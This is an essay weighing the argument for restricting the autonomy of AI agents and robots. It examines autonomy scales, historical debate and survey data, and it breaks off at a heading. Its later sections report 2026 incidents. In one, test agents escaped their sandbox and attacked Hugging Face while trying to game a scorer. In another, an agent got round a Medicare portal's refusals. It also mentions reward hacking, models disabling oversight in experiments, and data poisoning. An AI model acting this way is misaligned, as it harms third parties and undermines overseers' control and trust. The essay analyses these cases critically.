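# Regulating the autonomy of robots and AI: the argument for restriction and the reasons behind it

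## The argument for restricting machine autonomy

Robots and AI systems now do a lot of work without a person approving each step. A driverless taxi decides when to pull out into traffic. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, through software or a robot body, to reach a goal someone has set. It can spend hours sending messages or moving money while its user does something else. Many people think that rules should limit this freedom, because a machine that acts on its own choices may hurt someone. In a poll of 2,051 US adults reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The academic papers *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) oppose full autonomy but accept more limited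 kinds.

The reasoning behind this view, the restriction argument for short, usually runs as follows:

1. Autonomous machines make choices that no person has approved.
2. Some of those choices may harm people.
3. Therefore, rules should restrict machine autonomy.

Machine autonomy here means the range of choices a machine makes and carries out without a person approving each one. A restriction is any rule that narrows that range, from an outright ban to a cap on what a shopping agent may spend. A machine makes a choice, as the word is used here, when several actions are open to it and its own processing determines which one it takes, whether or not it has a mind.

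### What the common form leaves out

Both premises are true of a great many machines, and hardly anyone disputes them. The conclusion still doesn't follow. A surgeon's choices may harm people too, and no second surgeon approves each cut, yet few would infer from this alone that surgeons need tighter limits than they already have. To reach its conclusion the argument needs two more premises, which the people who use it rarely state:

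- A restriction would reduce the harm.
- The reduction would be worth what the restriction costs.

Restricting a machine's autonomy does not improve safety if the work passes to people who do it worse, or if the machine's freedom to choose never caused the harm. A faulty sensor, for example, may mislead a human operator just as badly. Some restrictions do reduce harm but impose burdens far out of proportion to the benefit. Requiring someone to walk beside every robot lawnmower would probably prevent a few foot injuries, but owners would lose the free time that the machine is meant to give them.

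A hypothetical case with invented figures illustrates the gap. A pharmacy chain wants an AI agent to renew 100,000 repeat prescriptions a year without a pharmacist approving each one. Pharmacists currently do the work, and their errors harm 20 patients a year. The agent's routine errors would harm 10, but that figure excludes any rare fault that might harm many patients at once.

The common form of the argument rules out the chain's plan immediately, because the agent would make choices nobody had approved, and about one in 10,000 of them would harm a patient. But if a regulator forbids the agent, pharmacists will go on renewing the prescriptions, and routine errors will harm 20 patients instead of 10.

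A milder restriction might do better, such as having the agent prepare each renewal and a pharmacist approve it before the medicine goes out. Whether this brings the figure below 10 depends on how many of the agent's mistakes the pharmacists catch and how often they overrule it when it is right. It also takes up the pharmacists' time, which is presumably what the chain hoped to save. Some restriction on the agent may well be justified, but the case for it has to rest on facts about what the restriction would change, and the common form of the argument includes none.

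### Two meanings of autonomy

The word "autonomy" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* distinguishes a strong notion, which philosophers treat as the basis of responsibility and personhood, from a weaker technical one, the degree to which a system operates without human control. The strong notion is moral autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself by reasons. A person who has it can consider a reason, reject it and answer for what follows. Machine autonomy is the weaker kind, and a machine can have a great deal of it without having any moral autonomy.

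The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, finds the same split in what people fear. One fear is of a future superintelligence that sets its own goals, and the other is of systems such as self-driving cars, to which people are already handing over control. Wheeler thinks the second is arguably more pressing. He also describes an account by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, of what would make a machine autonomous in a richer sense. For Boden, an agent is more autonomous the more its behaviour comes from inner mechanisms that its own experience has shaped, that it has generated for itself, and that it can reflect on and change. Wheeler doubts that this is enough for full autonomy, which he thinks also requires the ability to form and revise a life-plan.

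Boden's scale measures what goes on inside a machine, but machine autonomy depends just as much on the arrangements around it. If the pharmacy chain stopped having a pharmacist check its agent's work, the agent's machine autonomy would immediately jump. Its score on Boden's scale and its capability, meaning what it is able to do, would stay the same because the software would be identical.

The argument for restriction depends only on this thinner kind of autonomy, so its supporters do not have to show that a machine wants anything. The objection that computers have no will of their own does not answer the argument, because a car without a will can still run somebody over.

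Restricting a machine's autonomy is also different from regulating it. To regulate machines is to put them, or the people who make and use them, under rules of any kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia's list of the forms that technology policy can take runs from incentives and taxation to binding law, and many such measures leave a machine's choices unchanged. A law could require the pharmacy chain to insure itself against claims and to tell patients that software had handled their prescriptions, and the agent would still decide as before. A restriction also doesn't have to come from the state. The chain could bar its agent from renewing opioids even if no law required it. So a good argument for regulating AI may not be an argument for restricting its autonomy.

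### Asimov, Wiener and Samuel

The idea of governing robots by rule owes much of its fame to fiction. In 1942 Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his short story "Runaround" three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov later wrote stories about conflicts between these laws, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, show that the laws are hard to use even with a strict ranking. The laws have another weakness as a model for restriction. They place the limit inside the robot and rely on it to recognise harm, whereas a spending cap works even on a machine that cannot recognise harm.

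The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) later gave a more serious warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*. He attacked the popular belief that machines must always stay under people's control because nothing comes out of them except what people put in. Wiener argued that machines act much faster than people within a limited range of tasks. Even if people can in principle understand everything a machine does, they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished, when criticism is no longer any use. An off switch doesn't solve this, because a person also needs to know when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose program maximises output. Its owner could go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

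Wiener argued that machines could be unpredictable as well as fast. He pointed to programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, clearly outplayed their programmers, with tactics that could be quite unforeseen. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine that is too fast to interrupt had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

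Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who wrote the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that nobody put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer set. Two years later, Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the field as no threat to man, and Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

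Samuel's denial that machines have a will or moral autonomy is a fair answer to people who expect them to rebel, but it doesn't answer Wiener, whose warning doesn't depend on either. His bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what its program specifies. Samuel's 1981 verdict has more weight because it rests on two decades of experience, but the computers of those decades had rather little autonomy to restrict. In the same comments, Samuel remarked that Wiener had badly underrated in 1952 what computers would become able to do, which fits poorly with Samuel's reassurance.

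Wiener's article gives a strong reason to believe that a machine's unapproved choices may do harm before anyone can step in, but it does not propose a restriction or show that one would work. Its point about speed is also a reason to doubt any rule that depends on a person noticing trouble in time.

### Drivers, medicines, animals and children

Much of the argument's appeal comes from sounding like a familiar practice applied to a new case, and has little to do with its logic. Societies already restrict learner drivers, new medicines, dangerous animals and children before the particular driver or animal has hurt anybody. If a teenager has to pass a test before driving alone, it seems odd to let an untested machine drive itself on the same road.

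The comparison with drivers supports testing before permission, though a machine probably needs a different test. A driving test can be short because people resemble one another. An examiner who has watched someone handle a roundabout can assume that the same person will recognise a police officer waving traffic down. Nobody can safely make the same assumption about a machine, which may manage difficult tasks and fail at easy ones. However, one good set of results covers every copy running the same software, at least until the next update. The comparison does not support a permanent ban, since a learner who passes may drive alone.

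Medicines are a closer comparison. Regulators keep a new drug off the general market until its maker has tested it on patients, because nobody can tell by looking at a pill what it will do to thousands of people. An AI agent is similarly hard to inspect and may also be released in thousands of identical copies. Nearly all drugs may harm someone, so regulators ask whether the benefits outweigh the harm, typically relying on trials that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The argument for restriction needs the premises it left out, which are that an agent's harms outweigh its benefits and that it does worse than the alternative. The comparison with medicines weakens after approval, because an agent meets requests that nobody tested and its maker may alter it every few weeks, while a tablet keeps the chemistry it had in the trial.

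The comparison with dangerous animals is attractive because it lets people regulate machines without settling any question about moral autonomy. People fence in a tiger without first deciding whether it means harm, and in many legal systems its keeper must pay for injuries even after taking every care. Similar rules could easily apply to machines, but restricting machines can mean giving up more. A town loses very little when nobody may keep a tiger, whereas patients of the hypothetical pharmacy might lose a service that makes half as many harmful routine errors. People also know from long experience what tigers do and how high the fence has to be, and they have less experience with autonomous machines.

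The comparison with children is the weakest. Adults limit children's choices largely for the children's own good, and they know from experience with earlier children when to relax the limits. Machines don't mature in the same way, because a newer version may be better at almost everything but worse at the one task that matters. Parents also give children more freedom in large part because they expect them to become people who can answer for their own actions. The useful part of the comparison is the practice of allowing a little more freedom after each period of good conduct, which a pharmacy could do with an AI agent.

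Restrictions such as the driving licence apply before an individual has done any harm, but licences exist because drivers as a class have a long record of killing people. A new type of machine has no record, good or bad. Neither does a new drug, and the law requires evidence before a drug can go into general use. Of all the comparisons, this one seems to support the restriction argument best. However, it supports restriction only until the evidence is available, and that evidence may favour the machine.

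### Reasons other than the number of injuries

People who argue for restricting machine autonomy are often concerned about more than the number of patients or pedestrians hurt. Some object that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do in a new situation. Some fear irreversible harm, where even one failure would be unacceptable. Others worry that a machine may injure someone without anyone being fairly to blame. And some believe that people should make certain decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner, no matter how well a machine could make them.

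Surveys show that many people want to keep decisions in human hands. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 US adults, conducted in July and August 2026, about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision in these cases without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involvement at all. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain these views, since 72% had used at least one major AI tool. The researchers filled quotas and reweighted the answers instead of drawing a random sample, so the exact percentages call for some caution.

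Those answers don't show the motive, because respondents might have been worried about the machine's mistakes or might have objected to the machine deciding at all. A question in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. In March 2026, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,397 US adults and asked whether they would prefer to rely solely on an AI tool, solely on a human, or on both to read medical scans, supposing the AI had proven more accurate than a human. Of those asked, 81% chose both, 14% the human alone and 3% the AI alone, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points.

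Most of this is compatible with a wish to avoid harm, because the question described the AI as more accurate than a human but did not specify whether it was also more accurate than the two together. That wish is a harder way to explain the 14% who picked the reader described as less accurate. Either they did not believe the supposition or they cared more about something other than accuracy. A patient of the invented pharmacy who shared their outlook might accept that 20 is more than 10 and still want the pharmacist to decide.

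## How to establish what a machine decides for itself

A law that restricts machine autonomy needs some way to tell how much autonomy a machine has, and the usual labels are little help. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that even the term "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. The paper quotes two leading AI companies. OpenAI defines agents by their ability to accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Several researchers have proposed scales of autonomy to improve on these labels, but the scales don't all measure the same thing.

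### Three scales for AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues rank AI agents by how much the model controls what the program does. An agent normally consists of a trained model and some ordinary software around it. At the lowest of their five levels, the software displays what the model produces. At the second, the model picks between paths that a developer has set, such as sending a customer's message to billing or to repairs. At the third, it chooses which of the developer's functions to run, and with what inputs. At the fourth, it also decides whether to take another step or stop, so it can work through a long task. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it, and only this level counts as fully autonomous. Developers can keep a dangerous function out of the model's reach by not supplying it, except at the fifth level, where the model may be able to write the function itself.

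The paper's text defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which is narrower than the definition in its table of levels. A coding assistant that writes and runs code only inside a sealed-off folder is fully autonomous according to the table, but probably not according to the text.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, look at what the agent leaves for its user to do. They also use five levels, and name each one after the user's role:

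1. An operator plans the work, and the agent acts only when the operator calls on it or approves its suggestion.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any point.
3. A consultant gives advice and asks for changes while the agent plans and does most of the work.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
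5. An observer can read the agent's activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other influence.

On this scale the user may be another AI agent, so a low level of autonomy doesn't guarantee that a person is involved. An agent that needs approval at every step may get it from a machine.

Adewumi and colleagues adopt the oldest of the three scales, which comes from Zeigler's 1990 model of intelligent control. A level 1 system achieves the objectives it is given, a level 2 system can also adapt to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. Adewumi and colleagues call an AI system fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and lacks responsible human oversight.

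Zeigler's scale most closely matches the popular fear of a machine with its own goals, but it is a poor guide to danger. Adewumi and colleagues themselves consider a level 2 autonomous weapon enough to threaten humanity's existence without responsible oversight. It is also hard to tell when a machine has reached the top level. An agent told to cut a company's costs might decide to renegotiate the office lease. It would arguably have developed its own objective, but it may just have found a means to the one it was given.

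### The driving levels

Regulators have the most experience with automation scales for cars. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, introduced a five-level scale in May 2013, according to the Center for Automotive Research's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Overview and Comments*. In September 2016, federal guidance switched to the six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, as Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported.

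SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to the feature in use, so one car may operate at several levels in a single trip. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature steers or controls the speed, and a Level 2 feature does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without a person ready to take over, but it works only under set conditions, such as within one city centre. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled person could.

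SAE's definition of the driving task excludes choosing a destination. A Level 5 car may therefore rank no higher than level 2 on Zeigler's scale, because its passenger tells it where to go.

According to SAE International, no test can conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it intends the feature to work. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and can override it. The 2016 guidance accordingly let manufacturers determine the levels themselves, and NHTSA would tell them if it disagreed.

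SAE International also avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands. Legislators have been less careful. The West Virginia Legislature's *Fully Autonomous Vehicle Act* defines a "fully autonomous vehicle" as one designed to work without a human driver at Level 4 or 5, and cites the SAE standard. A Level 4 robotaxi confined to the middle of Charleston would meet that definition, but the standard specifically rejects the term "fully automated" for a Level 4 vehicle that can drive only in a particular city centre. The California Code of Regulations uses "autonomous vehicle" more broadly, for Levels 3, 4 and 5.

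The confusion has continued into 2026. In June a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* described as rules for "fully autonomous vehicles". But a Level 3 car still needs a person ready to take the wheel, and China, which helped draft the rules, plans to build on them with national standards for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

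### The pharmacy agent on each scale

The same product can get very different ratings on the scales, as the invented pharmacy agent shows. Suppose it reads each renewal request, looks up the patient's record, chooses which checks to run, decides when it has checked enough and sends out the medicine. If it can't complete a check, it holds the request and tells the patient to see a doctor. Its developers wrote every function it can use. Pharmacists can read its log and switch it off, but it never consults them.

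| Scale | What the scale measures | Where the agent falls | Is it "fully autonomous"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | How much of the program's course the model controls | Fourth of five levels, because it cannot write and run new code | No |
| Feng and colleagues | What the agent leaves for the user to do | Level 5, because pharmacists can only watch it or switch it off | Yes |
| Zeigler, as used by Adewumi and colleagues | Whether the system adapts and sets its own objectives | Level 2, because the chain sets its objective | No |
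| SAE International, by analogy | Who does the task, who handles failures, and under what conditions | Level 4, because it needs no help but handles only repeat prescriptions | No, though West Virginia's wording would make it a yes |

A ban on "fully autonomous" agents that used the definition in Mitchell and colleagues' table would not cover the pharmacy agent, but it would cover a harmless program that writes and runs a short script to sort its owner's holiday photos. A ban based on Feng and colleagues' top level would cover the pharmacy agent, but the chain could avoid it fairly easily. Requiring the agent to get a pharmacist's permission for opioids and nothing else would lower it to level 4.

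The agent would also be at level 4 if a pharmacist had to approve every renewal. The same level can therefore describe an agent that sends out nearly all of its 100,000 renewals without approval and one that sends out none without approval. A legislator worried about this product would do better to write "sends out medicine that no pharmacist has approved" than "fully autonomous".

### Autonomy and capability

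Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. To show this, they keep the agent's model, tools, working environment and task the same, and change only how it interacts with the user. The task is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At level 5, the same agent finds the literature, downloads data, writes the code to analyse it and hands over a finished report.

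A very capable system can run at a low level of autonomy because the software around the model can block an action until the user approves it. A developer might want this where mistakes have serious consequences, where someone has to be accountable for the result, or where the user is trying to learn the skill. Conversely, an agent that can use only a calculator may run all day with nobody watching.

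Feng and colleagues treat an agent's access to tools as separate from its autonomy and call it agency. In the argument for restriction, however, access to tools is part of machine autonomy, because it affects the range of choices a machine can carry out without approval. A pharmacy agent that can dispense opioids has more such choices than one with no access to them.

Separating autonomy from capability is useful, but the two are not fully independent. A low level of autonomy protects people only as long as the controls work, and a more capable agent may be better at getting around them. Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

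Their proposed test also reintroduces capability into the measure of autonomy. In what they call an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below the pass mark, the tester runs it again with more help, starting with simple approvals, then advice and closer collaboration. The agent's level depends on the least help with which it passes. An incompetent agent that never consults anybody would fail the first round and receive a low autonomy level, although in use it would act entirely alone. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but a regulator needs to know which actions the agent will take without help.

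Another of their proposals, the autonomy certificate, fits the regulator's need better. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would have to supply evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher, and renew the certificate when any of these changed, for example if the pharmacy chain gave its agent a new tool.

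### How much autonomy people give a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives some idea of what happens once an agent is in use. It examined Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can let it proceed without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions chose it in over 40%. This supports Feng and colleagues' claim, since users of the same product gave it very different amounts of freedom.

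Anthropic also measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The run length that only one in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. From mid-January the longest runs became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users had doubled and their projects had changed. A typical run lasted about 45 seconds throughout.

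A run's length is only a rough guide to how much the agent decided, because a faster model makes the same choices in fewer minutes and a slow computer may lengthen a run without adding choices. Automatic approval doesn't prove that nobody was watching. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, though experienced users may also have given the agent harder work. The rise in automatic approval need not mean that individual users became more trusting, since people who disliked the agent's mistakes may have quit long before their 750th session.

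The figures come from one company's product, used overwhelmingly for programming, and cover only late 2025 and early 2026. Neither of the two main trends measures harm. Programmers can often test the agent's work before anyone relies on it, so people in other jobs, such as pharmacists, might behave quite differently. Anthropic calls autonomy "not a fixed property" of a model or system, because it also depends on the product's design and on how users supervise it.

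### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who wants to know what a machine decides for itself therefore has to examine it in the setting where people will use it. Five questions get at most of what the scales leave out:

- **Which choices does it make without approval?** The answer should be a list of specific acts. The pharmacy agent might be free to renew a prescription but not to change the dose or substitute another drug.
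- **What resources can it use?** These include money, private records, tools and other agents. The ability to write and run code deserves particular attention, because it may let the agent do things that its developers never provided for.
- **How long can it act before a person checks?** The assessor should count actions as well as time. At 100,000 renewals a year, a weekly check would leave about 1,900 renewals unexamined in between.
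- **Can anyone undo what it does?** Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions in a sample of nearly a million appeared irreversible, but such percentages depend on what counts as an action. If the pharmacy agent took 100 steps over each renewal and only the last one sent out the medicine, just 1% of its steps might be irreversible, yet every renewal would include one.
- **Who can stop it, and what happens then?** An off-switch only helps if someone knows when to press it, as Wiener warned. Stopping can also be dangerous in itself. SAE International allows a Level 4 system to delay handing control to a passenger in the middle of a tight bend. If the pharmacy switches its agent off, patients may run out of tablets unless enough pharmacists are available to take over.

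## How to test whether autonomy adds to the harm

Restricting autonomy can reduce harm only if autonomy causes some of it. Even a complete list of what a machine decides for itself is not enough to establish this, because the harm may come from somewhere else. For example, a thief with a powerful AI tool can do a great deal of damage while approving every action the tool takes, and an agent with access to a hospital's records can leak them after a tired clerk clicks "approve".

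One test is to ask whether a particular harm would have happened if a person had chosen every step, with the same goal, information and tools. If so, the machine's autonomy did not add to it. The person should be an honest employee of ordinary competence, because a thief would do harm with or without autonomous machines. The tools have to stay the same because changing them could itself prevent the harm. For example, removing access to opioids would stop a pharmacist from sending out the wrong ones, just as it would stop an AI agent.

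### How autonomy could add to harm

Small errors can compound over a long task. If a task takes 100 steps and every one has to be right, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of success (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step the chance is about 90%, and at 95% it is below 1%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

A human clerk with the same error rate would do no better, so the arithmetic alone isn't an argument against machines. Autonomy matters if it removes checks that would catch errors between steps. If a person checked each step and corrected nine errors in ten, the agent's success rate would rise from 37% to about 90%. An agent that checked its own work equally well would get the same result without human approval. Not every failed step causes harm, either. If the invented pharmacy agent took 100 steps per renewal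 and got each step right 99% of the time, about 63,000 of its 100,000 renewals a year would contain a mistake. That is consistent with 10 harmed patients only if nearly all the mistakes are trivial or the agent corrects them.

Speed and scale are a more distinctive danger. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A person who had to approve each post would probably have given up or asked what was going on long before the last one.

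Scale is most dangerous when combined with a common fault, an error shared by every copy or every decision of a machine, because the harm repeats until someone notices. If the pharmacy agent misread one abbreviation, it could repeat the mistake in any of the roughly 270 renewals it handles each day. This is partly a danger of automation in general, since a spreadsheet with a wrong formula also repeats its error without deciding anything. Autonomy makes it worse by removing the wait for approval, which would otherwise limit the machine to a person's pace.

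Mitchell and colleagues warn that steps that are safe one at a time may also combine to cause harm. Suppose the pharmacy agent renews a patient's blood thinner on Monday and, on Thursday, an anti-inflammatory painkiller that another doctor prescribed. Each renewal matches its prescription, but the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. Requiring a pharmacist to approve each renewal might achieve little, because a pharmacist who saw them one at a time could easily approve both. A pharmacist who looked at the patient's whole treatment would be more likely to notice the danger.

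A machine may also reach its goal in a way nobody intended. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding them for a high score, and "reward hacking" means getting that score in an unwanted way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. A person steering the boat would have understood that it was a race. People also exploit badly chosen targets. If a call centre pays by the number of calls, some staff will hang up early. But staff usually know when they are cheating and what their employer would think of it, and the risk of dismissal restrains them.

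Mitchell and colleagues describe how an attacker could hijack an agent, obtain confidential information from it, and use that information to ruin the user's reputation or finances and to find new victims. Adewumi and colleagues write that attackers can also tamper with a system during training, and cite studies in which fewer than 50 corrupted samples were sometimes enough to make a system misbehave as the attacker chose. This harm begins with misuse, but autonomy adds to it when a person would have found the attacker's instruction strange and ignored it. That won't always be the case, since many people obey fraudulent emails.

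Finally, autonomy may remove a person who would have said no. Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and recognised the mistake. The case is a strong reason to keep someone able to question the machine when the stakes are that high. It is a weaker reason to do so in ordinary work, where the person may have neither the time nor the information to object.

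### The risk analysis by Mitchell and colleagues

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to people increase with a system's autonomy. They base this on a review of statements about agents' abilities, benefits and harms in research, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. From these statements they listed 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency. For each value they described benefits and risks, then judged how the balance changes as an agent moves up their five levels of autonomy.

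They judge that the risk grows for nine of the values, including safety, security, privacy and accuracy. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability), they find the benefits may grow as well as the risk. For example, an accurate agent saves its user more time the more it does alone, while an inaccurate one may leave errors that take longer to fix than the original job.

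The paper's reasoning is most persuasive on security. Developers can block an agent from communicating with outsiders until it reaches the fifth level, where code the agent wrote may open a breach they didn't foresee. The reasoning is weaker elsewhere. For example, the paper marks the risks of humanlike behaviour, such as emotional dependence, as rising with autonomy, but its text states only that these risks exist at every level.

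Mitchell and colleagues did not measure accident rates, and a growing list of possible risks does not show that injuries are increasing. Counting nine values against five does not settle the matter either, since one serious safety risk could outweigh a great deal of convenience.

It is also hard to attribute the increase to autonomy, because an agent at the top level has less supervision than the others and can also write and run new code, which they cannot. If it did more harm, the cause might be the lack of supervision, the extra capability or both. A better study would give two groups of users the same agent, require approval for each action in only one group, and count the accidents in both. Until somebody does this for a given product, the analysis by Mitchell and colleagues is best used as a list of possible risks to investigate.

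### Twelve arguments against full autonomy

Adewumi and colleagues offer twelve arguments against full autonomy, several of which would apply to a machine with no autonomy. They worry about blind trust and cite students who rely on AI and stop thinking critically, but an AI system can mislead a student without taking any action. They also point out that facial recognition systems have been much less accurate for some races and for one gender. A police officer who must approve every match may still arrest the wrong person.

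Adewumi and colleagues also rely on the OECD's count of AI incidents reported in the media. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose to over 600 from February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched. They infer that full autonomy would most likely bring still more incidents. But ChatGPT mainly answered questions at that time, so the rise more likely came from more people using AI and more journalists writing about it.

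The argument most directly about autonomy is that AI systems may sidestep human control. Adewumi and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced models tried to disable oversight controls after researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. A machine that succeeded would have more autonomy than anyone had granted it, and any rule that relied on those controls would stop working. The nudging weakens the evidence somewhat, because the experiments don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

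Their argument about reward hacking also concerns autonomy, since an agent with more freedom has more ways to cheat. Their fear that a machine might replace its assigned goal with one that threatens humanity concerns autonomy too, although here they have to extrapolate a long way from laboratory tests.

Adewumi and colleagues also point out that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, may leave out things that influenced the result. A supervisor who relies on it might therefore approve an action that a fuller account would have led them to stop. This is a good reason to worry about autonomous machines, but it also raises doubts about their proposed remedy, responsible human oversight.

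Adewumi and colleagues also reply to six objections. One is that a truly autonomous agent would have to be ethical, because for Kant acting autonomously means acting on universal moral principles. They answer that humans are the model for such autonomy, and humans still wage wars and discriminate. This answer is sound, and the objection also confuses moral autonomy with machine autonomy. They have a good reply, too, to the hope that developers could simply make every AI friendly from the start. They point out that many developers already try, and that one team found that training a model to be helpful partly conflicts with training it to be harmless.

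Two of the other replies are weaker. One reply, to the objection that companies already have safety protocols such as testing by outside experts, is that protocols do not guarantee safety. That is true, but human oversight doesn't guarantee it either. The other reply, to the objection that keeping humans involved slows progress, is that removing people would leave them feeling redundant. Perhaps it would, but someone waiting for a new medicine could reasonably ask how many people would die because of the delay.

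### The break-in at Hugging Face

Events in 2026 provided better evidence, because nobody had designed the agents' work to provoke misbehaviour. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had permission to attack a target program inside an isolated test environment, but not to contact the other agents or anyone outside.

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and they were looking for some way to get a passing score. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing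 because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to fool.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

An honest employee choosing every step would almost certainly not have attacked another company to pass a test. The agents' written reasoning often described the attack as outside their task, and some agents declined to take part. One agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A human supervisor would probably have refused at that point, so the agents' autonomy seems to have added to the harm.

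Autonomy was one of several causes. Less capable agents could not have broken in, and OpenAI had left off protections that it uses in its public products. In later tests, running a model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make it more than 100 times less prone to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also has a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it was not running during the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that it would have alerted security staff more than a day beforehand. These are a company's judgements about its own failure, made with hindsight, but they suggest that measures well short of approving every step might have prevented the attack.

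OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, too many for people to approve every step. Having a person choose each action would have required a far smaller test. METR's investigation faced a similar difficulty. Its team of three had six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents. METR describes these agents as often unreliable, so its figures are approximate.

### The Australian Medicare portal

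The task in the Medicare case was much more innocent. In another internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines and allowed it to search online. On 18 June 2026 the agent requested data from a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site refused some of the requests. The agent got round the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

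IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names. The portal did not hold patients' medical histories or bank details. By late September, investigators had found no sign that the agent had seen anyone's personal information. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) notes that the agent might also have affected three other government websites.

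A human researcher who met the same refusal would probably have emailed the department or left the figure out. Some people do break into government computers, but few would risk prosecution under Australian law for a table of medical spending. The breach therefore looks like a result of autonomy, even though the known harm was slight. It also shows the risk of judging an agent by its task alone, because looking up public statistics does not sound dangerous.

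Much of the Australian government's anger was about the 84 days that passed before OpenAI told it about the breach. The company took 54 days to discover the breach, and said it spent the next 30 "validating and investigating the facts" before notifying the government. A restriction on the agent might have prevented the breach, but people's decisions caused the 30-day delay.

### OpenAI's list of 19 cases

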